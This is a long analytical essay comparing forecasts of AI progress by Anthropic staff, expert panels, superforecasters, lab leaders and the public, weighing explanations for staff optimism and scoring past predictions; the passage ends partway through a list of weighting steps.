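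The heads of the labs expected far faster progress than the panel did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. That scenario matches only some of what the lab leaders were predicting.

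### Lining the surveys up

Anthropic compared its staff with the public, while the striking result from the panels concerns how industry professionals compare with other experts. The experts on the longitudinal panel also expected more progress than the public did, predicting more in 71% of comparisons and less in 21%.

If optimism about AI follows a bell curve, and everyone above the same cut-off answers yes to the Nobel question, the 91% of staff and 39% of adults who said yes imply that the two groups' averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. On the panel, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. By the same method, that is a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the two questions were comparable, around half of the gap between Anthropic staff and the public would be a gap between experts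 of any kind and the public.

Most members of the panel's industry group were also not lab staff. Only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. If those 20 were a full standard deviation more optimistic than everyone else, and the other 56 had the same views as experts outside the group, the industry group's median would shift by only a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison of groups this small would usually miss a difference of that size.

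But the panel asked many questions, and a consistent lean among lab staff should have raised the total number of significant differences. A rough calculation from the sizes of the four expert groups gives the following:

| Lean of staff at the five companies, in standard deviations | Share of all comparisons that would be significant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | about 7.5% |
| 1 | about 15% |
| 1.6 | about 25% |

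The observed 7.8% fits a lean of about half a standard deviation. It might also be chance, because the same people answered many related questions, so the comparisons aren't independent. A lean of 1.6 standard deviations is hard to reconcile with the panel's results. So lab staff in general probably didn't differ from other experts in 2025 as much as Anthropic's staff differed from the public in 2026, though they may well have differed by less.

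The questions differed in difficulty too. An AI that can make one Nobel-level discovery meets Anthropic's test. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Someone could be almost certain that AI will meet Anthropic's test by 2030 and still think the rapid scenario unlikely.

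The same person could also expect growth of 2.5%. Economists on the Chicago panel said they expected nothing dramatic because of slow adoption, possible bottlenecks in infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. Even in the rapid scenario, the experts forecast growth of only around 4%, less than the 5.4% Anthropic's model gives for the median member of the public. When the public forecast growth directly, their median was 2.5%. The two samples came from different polls at different times, but the model seems a likelier reason for the gap between 2.5% and 5.4% than a change in beliefs. The 17.1% for staff therefore depends on the model as well as on what staff believe.

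The longitudinal panel's first waves took place a year before Anthropic's poll, and opinions about AI can change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated its poll of the public in late September 2026, the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about five weeks. Lab staff might have been close to other experts in 2025 and moved away since, or the other experts might have moved too. Asking the panel Anthropic's eight questions would show which happened.

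None of this explains the lab leaders' forecasts, which they volunteered rather than gave in a survey. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why volunteered forecasts tend to be early. Suppose ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to. Someone who expects AI in a decade is also more worried or excited than someone who expects it in a century, and so more likely to speak up. In a survey, people who care little about the subject answer too. AI Impacts very roughly estimated that the bias shifts median dates by less than a decade, but it made that estimate when typical forecasts were much further away.

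A chief executive's forecast is subject to more selection than an internal staff poll. People who expect AI soon are more likely to found an AI company, and journalists are more likely to quote a founder who gives a startling date. Journalists don't choose who answers an internal poll, so the staff's 91% is better evidence of what people at a lab believe than anything Amodei has published.

### An estimate of decades

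AI Impacts tried to measure the difference between insiders and outsiders long before any of these surveys. It found that other AI researchers gave dates two decades later than researchers on human-level AI, and that people outside the field gave dates several decades later still. It concluded that selection for optimism had made published predictions too early "by roughly decades".

AI Impacts acknowledged that the samples of outsiders were small and ambiguous. It also named causes other than selection, such as wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take. Futurists, who write about the future but don't necessarily build the technology, gave slightly earlier dates than researchers working on human-level AI. If that small difference is real, people can arrive at very early dates without technical knowledge or a job in the field.

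It isn't clear how to apply a correction measured in decades to a forecast for 2030. Suppose the optimists in the old data expected human-level AI in 20 years and everyone else expected it in 40. We could correct an optimist's forecast by adding 20 years or by doubling the wait. If someone in 2026 predicts 2030, the first method gives 2050 and the second gives 2034. We can't tell from the old data which is right, so they are better evidence that a lean existed than of how large it is now.

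### Five explanations

Staff could be more optimistic than outsiders because optimists apply, because the company hires them, because staff know things that outsiders don't, because colleagues persuade one another, or because they own shares. Each explanation predicts something different about when a person's view changes:

| Explanation | On the first day | After a few years | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
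| Self-selection | Already optimistic, as are most applicants | Little change | Little change |
| Hiring for belief | More optimistic than rejected applicants | Little change | Little change |
| Inside knowledge | Like other experts | More optimistic, most of all in research jobs | Fades as the knowledge goes out of date |
| Socialisation | Like other experts | More optimistic in every department | Drifts back |
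| Pay or shares | Optimistic once there are shares to own | Moves with their value | Lasts until the person sells |

Unlike a single company-wide total, polls that separated staff by start date and department, and followed people who left, would help a lot in deciding between these explanations. Sacher and colleagues favour the one based on experience. They infer that staff and the public have had different experiences of AI, rather than that they hold different theories about the economy, because the two groups think alike about how AI would affect jobs. Another piece listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page goes further in its title, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*. To show that the work shapes expectations, a researcher would need to know what people expected before they started.

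### Who applies, and whom the company picks

Believers make up 39% of the public and 91% of Anthropic's staff. If nobody at Anthropic had ever changed their mind, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as non-believers to end up there (the odds are 39 to 61 in the public and 91 to 9 among staff). But the company doesn't recruit from the whole public. If 70% of the engineers, lawyers and others who might realistically work there already believed it, believers would need to be only about four times as likely to end up there, which is easy to imagine.

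There is good evidence that this sorting happened early on. Most of the first employees came from the AI safety community, and Nolan adds that many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. But these early employees are now a small part of the company. If there were 500 of them and all expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 90% of the other 4,500 employees would still have to expect one to produce the poll's total. Later recruits must therefore have arrived with the belief too, or acquired it at work.

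*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) suggests that much of the selection happens before anyone picks an employer. When Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, his other offer was a short contract at OpenAI. He says he decided when an Anthropic co-founder said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. That is a reason to choose one lab over another, and people who thought AI would come late would probably not have been considering either offer. However, this is one person's memory, four years later, of a company that was then much smaller.

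There is less evidence that hiring selects for belief. The culture interviews described earlier test values, but they could select for belief indirectly, since a candidate who thinks advanced AI is a century away may struggle to sound serious about giving up the company's ambitions for the sake of safety. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. None of these qualities has much to do with when someone expects advanced AI to arrive. The best test would be to compare the forecasts of successful and rejected candidates, but only the company could do that.

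### What staff can see

Staff see things that outsiders don't. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

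Someone who has watched this happen to their own job might reasonably expect more of it. But code isn't the same as scientific discovery, and much of the extra code may be work nobody would have bothered with before. The figures also come from a company with a commercial reason to publish impressive ones.

Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can already do. This counts somewhat against inside knowledge as the main explanation, because staff may know of unreleased models that are better than anything the public has used, and that knowledge should affect their judgments about the present first. The agreement could be a coincidence, though, if advertising leads ordinary people to overrate today's AI while staff know both its hidden strengths and its faults. Staff may also know more about the rate of improvement than about its present level. For example, they may have seen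 three models in a row beat the company's own expectations, which a question about today's AI wouldn't measure.

Experience of using AI doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In a survey of people who use Claude, expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" whatever their experience, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. If everyday use made people more optimistic, heavy users should have expected faster progress than beginners. (All of them had chosen to use Claude, so the survey can't show how they differ from people who haven't.)

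Outside evaluators have seen some of the private evidence. METR, a group that tests AI models and assesses their risks, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

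Outsiders can't see some important evidence, so a lab employee who says "you would agree if you had seen what I have" may be right. But the people who looked at that evidence most closely didn't find that it settled the matter. The poll covered every department, and many of the 1,334 who answered can't have seen much of the research data. The total doesn't show whether researchers were much more optimistic than recruiters and lawyers, but unless they were, something other than that data must explain most of the 91%.

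### Talks from the chief executive

Anthropic has an unusually direct way of spreading beliefs among its staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Amodei leads the workforce through twice-monthly company-wide talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", as well as essays and long memos.

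If socialisation explains the gap, many of the 1,334 staff are like the guru's followers, because they are passing on the views of one man whose forecasts outsiders can already read.

How well the talks persuade people is a separate question. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within a few years. Staff persuaded of this should link AI doing their own job with people losing their jobs more closely than the public does. Sacher and colleagues found that the link was about equally strong in both groups. This is only weak evidence against socialisation, because Amodei's warnings appeared in newspapers as well as company memos and could have influenced both groups.

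Staff can also contradict Amodei in public. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the expectations survey, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The two disagree less than the headline suggests, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years. Still, a company that punished any departure from its chief executive's message would probably not have let its head of economics write this. A real change in what people believe therefore seems a better explanation than pressure on what they report.

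### Shares

At the flotation, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. Staff were polled three months earlier, in August, but they already owned shares then and had good reason to think about their value. People in that position would find it pleasant to believe that AI will soon make great discoveries.

Some lab employees have less at stake than the average suggests. When Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked if he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. An employee with $40 million in equity who had made that pledge would keep about $13 million. The pledge weakens the personal motive but doesn't remove it, and donors also like to see their donations grow.

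Employees of AI companies on the Chicago panel gave the same median growth forecast as economists. This is some evidence against the idea that owning shares makes lab staff more optimistic about AI. The shares pay off only if AI earns a great deal of money, so we would expect shareholders to be especially optimistic about the economy. However, the panel covers several companies and ended before Anthropic's flotation.

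People who aren't paid by a lab can also believe that AI will become very powerful. More than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the flotation and demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Researchers who think this must also expect AI to become very powerful. These examples show that people can hold the belief without owning shares, but shares may still influence those who own them. Some former employees may also own shares.

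The evidence suggests that self-selection into the field is a large part of the answer, and probably the largest. It fits the early recruits, the old gap between groups of researchers, and the critics who share the labs' expectations but not their profits. Inside knowledge probably adds something for research staff. Socialisation could influence staff in an obvious way, but no effect has been measured. A modest effect of shares is the hardest to rule out with these data, because nearly everyone in the poll had some.

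### "Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked as an AI safety researcher, combined several of these explanations in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that people and organisations in the field had financial and social reasons to promote short timelines. A short timeline makes the work seem urgent, which helps to attract money and attention, so outsiders should be suspicious when people who benefit from that urgency keep concluding that timelines are short.

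One reply was that "scam" is the wrong word for an honest report of unconsciously biased reasoning. The objection matters because outsiders can correct a sincere bias more easily than a deliberate exaggeration. But Taylor's argument about incentives doesn't depend on dishonesty. If funders prefer organisations with short timelines, those organisations will grow even if everyone in them is sincere and nobody changes their mind, as happened with the cardiologists whom drug companies supported.

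Her argument also applies to funders. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was setting up a team to examine the beliefs behind its grants. In *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, he recalls a summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." People who found those hypotheses silly were unlikely to apply. The funder then paid for research on whether they were true, and one of the team's leaders later went to work at a lab.

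But Open Philanthropy also funded the Chicago study, in which every group's median forecast for growth was close to the historical trend. This is some evidence that the funder wasn't only looking for support for short timelines. However, it is a single case, and we don't know what other studies the funder might have declined to support.

Sceptics are self-selected too. Someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to spend a career on it, and may become an economist who studies something else. Sceptics also face incentives. A professor who wrongly predicts explosive growth looks more foolish to colleagues than one who wrongly predicts 2%, because many others will have made the same mistake as the second.

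Organisers choose superforecasters for accuracy and not for their opinions, but this may still favour people with a particular outlook. Most of the superforecasters on the longitudinal panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Forecasters in such tournaments often do well by expecting things to stay much as they are, so those who succeed may be slow to predict dramatic change. That is a good habit for most questions but perhaps a bad one for a technology that is changing quickly. On the longitudinal panel, superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%. Judging whether that caution made them more accurate requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

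The objection "they would say that" applies to nearly everyone with an opinion on timelines, and someone who uses it only against lab staff will forecast dates that are too late.

### A letter from the staff

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They seemed to be speaking against their own interest, since slower development could make their shares worth less and their jobs less secure. An outsider might therefore take the letter as good evidence that they really believe AI is advancing fast.

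But outsiders can't be sure that the letter was unwelcome to the companies. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and in November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large labs can afford outside testing more easily than new competitors can.

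Sacks was replying to Amodei's plan, not the staff letter, but the same suspicion could extend to the letter, since its signers may own shares in the companies that such rules would protect. This motive would make a signature weaker evidence that the signer expects rapid progress. Suppose 20% of staff who expect rapid progress would sign out of concern, and so would 5% of those who don't. Staff who expect rapid progress are then four times as likely to sign as the others. If another 15% of each group would sign because regulation would help their employer, the figures become 35% and 20%, and the ratio drops to 1.75.

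That seems too cynical for most of the signatories. The letter asked for tools to slow all the leading companies down, including their own, which would be an odd way to describe a rule that merely shut out newcomers. An engineer who wanted to protect the value of her shares could more simply have kept quiet. A more serious limit on the letter as evidence of sincerity is that signing required little sacrifice. Nobody had to give up a salary or sell a share, and because the letter asked for a collective effort, no signatory was asking their own company to fall behind its rivals. Jacob Coxon gave up more by resigning, so his resignation is better evidence of sincerity.

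Even if the signatories were completely sincere, the letter doesn't show how soon they expect advanced AI. Someone who puts the chance of a dangerous acceleration by 2030 at 15% has good reason to sign, and so does someone who puts it at 90%. The signatories were also a minority of lab staff, since Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November. The letter does show that many people inside the labs take rapid progress seriously enough to want the government involved. Finding out when lab staff expect advanced AI would require asking both the signatories and the colleagues who didn't sign.

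## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been borne out?

If lab staff expect fast progress mainly because optimists apply for the jobs, their forecasts should tend to be too early. If they expect it because of what they have seen at work, their forecasts should beat those of outsiders. Dated forecasts with known outcomes could help distinguish these explanations, but ordinary staff have published almost none. The forecasts available to score come from superforecasters, expert panels, a few lab leaders, and independent writers who believe in fast progress.

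### A tournament in 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that now have outcomes. Four of them were about AI. Three of these were about language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard it reached in July 2025.

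| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same surge in language models raised all four results, so the evidence in the experts' favour is closer to a single one of these ratios than to their product, about 65 to 1, which would apply if the outcomes were independent.

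The climate questions, though there are only two, suggest that the AI experts' advantage over superforecasters may owe less to knowledge than it appears. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which is what we would see if each field attracts people who are optimistic about it. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate for climate technology, which advanced slowly.

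Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

### Mathematics came early

In 2025 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert said 60%. A quarter said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

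The event came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. An internal AI system found the proof, which comes with a version that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it the same day.

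The median expert gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, so a solution in 2026 doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the timing is surprising. If the chance was the same every year, the forecast implied only about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026, and most experts presumably thought the early years less likely than the later ones.

Other forecasters did worse. More than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd had himself argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, but he still gave a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as one of the few who predicted it. When many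 people make bold public predictions, someone will usually be right, so one success tells us little about Schmidt as a forecaster.

The panel also underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but by Todd's account the best score was already 94% in September 2026. On a set of hard programming problems, the median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That jump was smaller than it looks, though. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had already solved three between them.

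### From hours to a working week

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that AI can complete. It times human experts on a large set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the time horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed at four in five tasks that take an expert two hours.

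The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so almost all the progress that the experts expected by December had happened within three weeks.

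METR has since published measurements on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. We can't compare that week directly with the panel's 3.4 hours, because it probably refers to a 50% success rate and the panel forecast the 80% horizon. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from May, it will pass eight hours in about October and reach around 14 hours at the end of December, four times the experts' median. The median expert expected it to pass eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

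These levels are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. But it also found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 14 hours by 2.3 gives about six hours, so the panel would still have underestimated progress.

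People who expect fast progress have also missed on this measure, in both directions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to over 100. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon should be around 50 hours at the end of the year at the reported pace, which is above her January range and about half of her March guess. She seems to have corrected too far, though the new set of tasks makes the comparison rough.

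### Lab leaders and their deadlines

Lab leaders have mostly predicted dates that were too early. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that within three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, AI would write 90% of code (Intelligibberish, *The Prediction Reckoning*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent public predictions, counts this as a miss. It also counts as misses Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction about the end of radiologists. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true.

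One in five is a poor score, but the scorecard isn't a fair sample. It consists of the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the most startling, and forecasts with early deadlines are the first to fail. A forecast that something will take until 2054 can be proved wrong before then only if it happens early.

Grades also depend on the grader. The scorecard counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI in 2025 functioning "more like employees". Two of its writers judged the passage containing those words fairly accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The two forecasts are close enough that a single grader would probably have given them similar marks.

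Todd is kinder to the lab leaders. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. This adds at most a year to a six-month forecast, but stretching a ten-year forecast by the same proportion could add two decades.

The most important forecast of this kind can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official statement from March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI may already meet that standard in mathematics, but it probably won't in most disciplines by early 2027, though Todd's rule would give the forecast until about 2031.

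Ordinary lab staff didn't make any of these missed forecasts and may not have agreed with them. Anthropic's August poll was mainly about 2030, so nobody can score its forecasts yet. The 20 panel members who worked at the five big companies have made forecasts for specific dates since 2025, and some of the outcomes are now known, but the published results combine these members with the larger industry group. Scoring the 20 separately would be the quickest way to start a track record for lab staff.

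### Believers outside the labs

*AI 2027* is a better test of belief in fast progress than a chief executive's remarks because it makes many numerical predictions. It describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities it predicted had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in, which means that a year of predicted progress takes about 16 months.

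They graded themselves, and the result depends on the method. The 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight, while averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% even in February. Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%. He also points out that the scenario showed the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. Their medians could therefore have been about right even if the scenario ran somewhat ahead of events.

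A survey of 421 people for the website AI Digest tested a larger group. Half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
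| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the five tests, these believers weren't too optimistic overall. They were close on two, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public alarm. With their junior AI careers and short timelines, they resemble lab staff more than most panels do. But they were mainly readers of a newsletter and followers on social media, so we can't use their record to judge forecasts by people inside the companies.

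### Lean and discrimination

When progress is fast, forecasters who always predict fast progress score well even if they can't judge which milestones will be met. Suppose ten milestones each have a deadline, and eight are met on time. Someone who predicted that all ten would be met gets eight right. Someone who can judge each milestone correctly 80% of the time also gets eight right, on average. If progress were slow and only two were met, the first person would get two right, while the second would still average eight. AI progress has mostly been fast in the last few years, so we can't tell from a good score in those years whether a forecaster has good judgment or always predicts fast progress.

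A forecaster needs two separate things to get dates right: little lean towards dates that are too early or too late, and discrimination, the ability to tell which milestones come first. Suppose four milestones arrive in 2028, 2030, 2033 and 2037. Maria predicts each one two years too early. Paul predicts 2030 for all four. A sceptic gets the order and the gaps right but predicts each one seven years too late.

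| | Maria | Paul | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the 2028 milestone | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Forecast for the 2030 milestone | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Forecast for the 2033 milestone | 2031 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Forecast for the 2037 milestone | 2035 | 2030 | 2044 |
| Average error (lean) | 2 years early | 2 years early | 7 years late |
| Typical error | 2 years | 3.9 years | 7 years |
| Typical error after removing the lean | 0 | 3.4 years | 0 |

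The last three rows fit together by a simple rule:

typical error² = lean² + (typical error after removing the lean)².

For Paul that is 15.5 = 4 + 11.5. Maria and Paul have the same lean, so comparing their average errors can't distinguish them. Paul also looks much better than the sceptic until an outsider learns to subtract seven years from every date the sceptic gives. After that correction, the sceptic is as useful as Maria, while Paul offers only one date.

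The problem is worse if the outsider scores them at the end of 2030, when only the first two milestones have arrived. Paul's typical error is then 1.4 years and Maria's is 2, so Paul appears to be the better forecaster even though he gave every question the same answer. He has an advantage because early scoring counts only the milestones that came soon, and those favour him.

Most scores of real forecasts measure only whether they tend to be too early or too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts gave dates for a list of milestones. Of the 12 milestones it scores, the experts put six too early and six too late. They had no consistent bias in either direction, unlike the researchers who later expected a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in 2054. But this count doesn't show whether the experts predicted the milestones in the right order.

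*AI 2027* offers some evidence about discrimination. A bias towards predicting fast progress would, on its own, have left every measure behind schedule by a similar amount. Instead, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead at the end of 2025, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion, while software tests and the speed-up of AI research were behind. Todd reports that by September 2026 the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with a predicted $38 billion. *AI 2027* was fairly accurate about the overall speed of progress but less accurate about which things would move fastest.

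The AI Digest survey shows that a judgment of forecasters' accuracy can depend on which starting scores are used. Based on the scores they were first shown, forecasters expected Cybench to gain the least of the four tests scored in percentages, and it gained nearly the most. But OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the starting scores. Based on the updated scores, forecasters correctly predicted that OSWorld and Cybench would gain the most.

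To compare lab staff with outsiders, researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions in the same week, with the same starting figures, so that an unusually good year for AI would affect both groups' forecasts alike. The questions should also cover abilities that labs don't train their models for, and some that will probably arrive late, since a list of coding tests would favor anyone who generally expects fast progress.

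Asking forecasters which of two milestones will come first would be better still, because a constant bias toward early or late dates doesn't change the order. Someone guessing would get half of such pairs right. Distinguishing a group that gets 70% right from one that gets 60% would take roughly 180 independent pairs if each group answered its own set, and probably fewer if both answered the same pairs. Existing surveys have far fewer than 180 pairs, and pairs that share a milestone aren't independent.

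### From next year to 2040

A forecaster who can tell which events are likely next year may still be no guide to the 2030s. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the risk of long-term catastrophe. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for tests than people who expected them later, but were about as accurate.

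One reason is that people who agree about tests can still disagree about what the tests mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, who expects advanced AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is over whether high scores are a sign that human-level AI is close. If a test result had a 90% chance of occurring if advanced AI arrives by 2030, and a 60% chance if it arrives much later, the result would favour the earlier arrival by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who had put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 20% should then raise it to 27%.

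Progress on work that can't be checked automatically is a better test of the two views. In METR's November update, models tried to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Suppose the chance of useful AI-designed tests by the end of 2027 is 50% on the "soon" view and 10% on the "late" view. If such tests arrive by then, the same listener should raise their probability for the "soon" view from 20% to 56%.

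Data from inside the companies is also evidence against applying test results directly to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's measurements with figures on research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This doesn't vindicate the panel's forecasts, since the panel was asked about METR's measure, but someone who predicted that measure perfectly could still give far too early a date for when AI will replace a researcher.

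Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. A good record on capabilities is therefore a reason to trust a forecaster about capabilities a year or two ahead, but a much weaker reason to trust their date for an AI that transforms the economy.

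The tournament's next questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

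## What weight should each source get?

A reader who wants a date for advanced AI now can't wait for lab staff to build up a track record. They have forecasts from several sources, which probably lean in different directions, and they have to decide how much each should count. One way to do this takes five steps:

1. Group the forecasts by common origin. People who work at the same lab, or who rely on the same data or the same guru, belong together.
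2. Find each group's average and correct it for the group's expected lean.
3. Widen the group's uncertainty to allow for shared error and for doubt about the correction.
4. Estimate how strongly the groups' errors correlate with each other.
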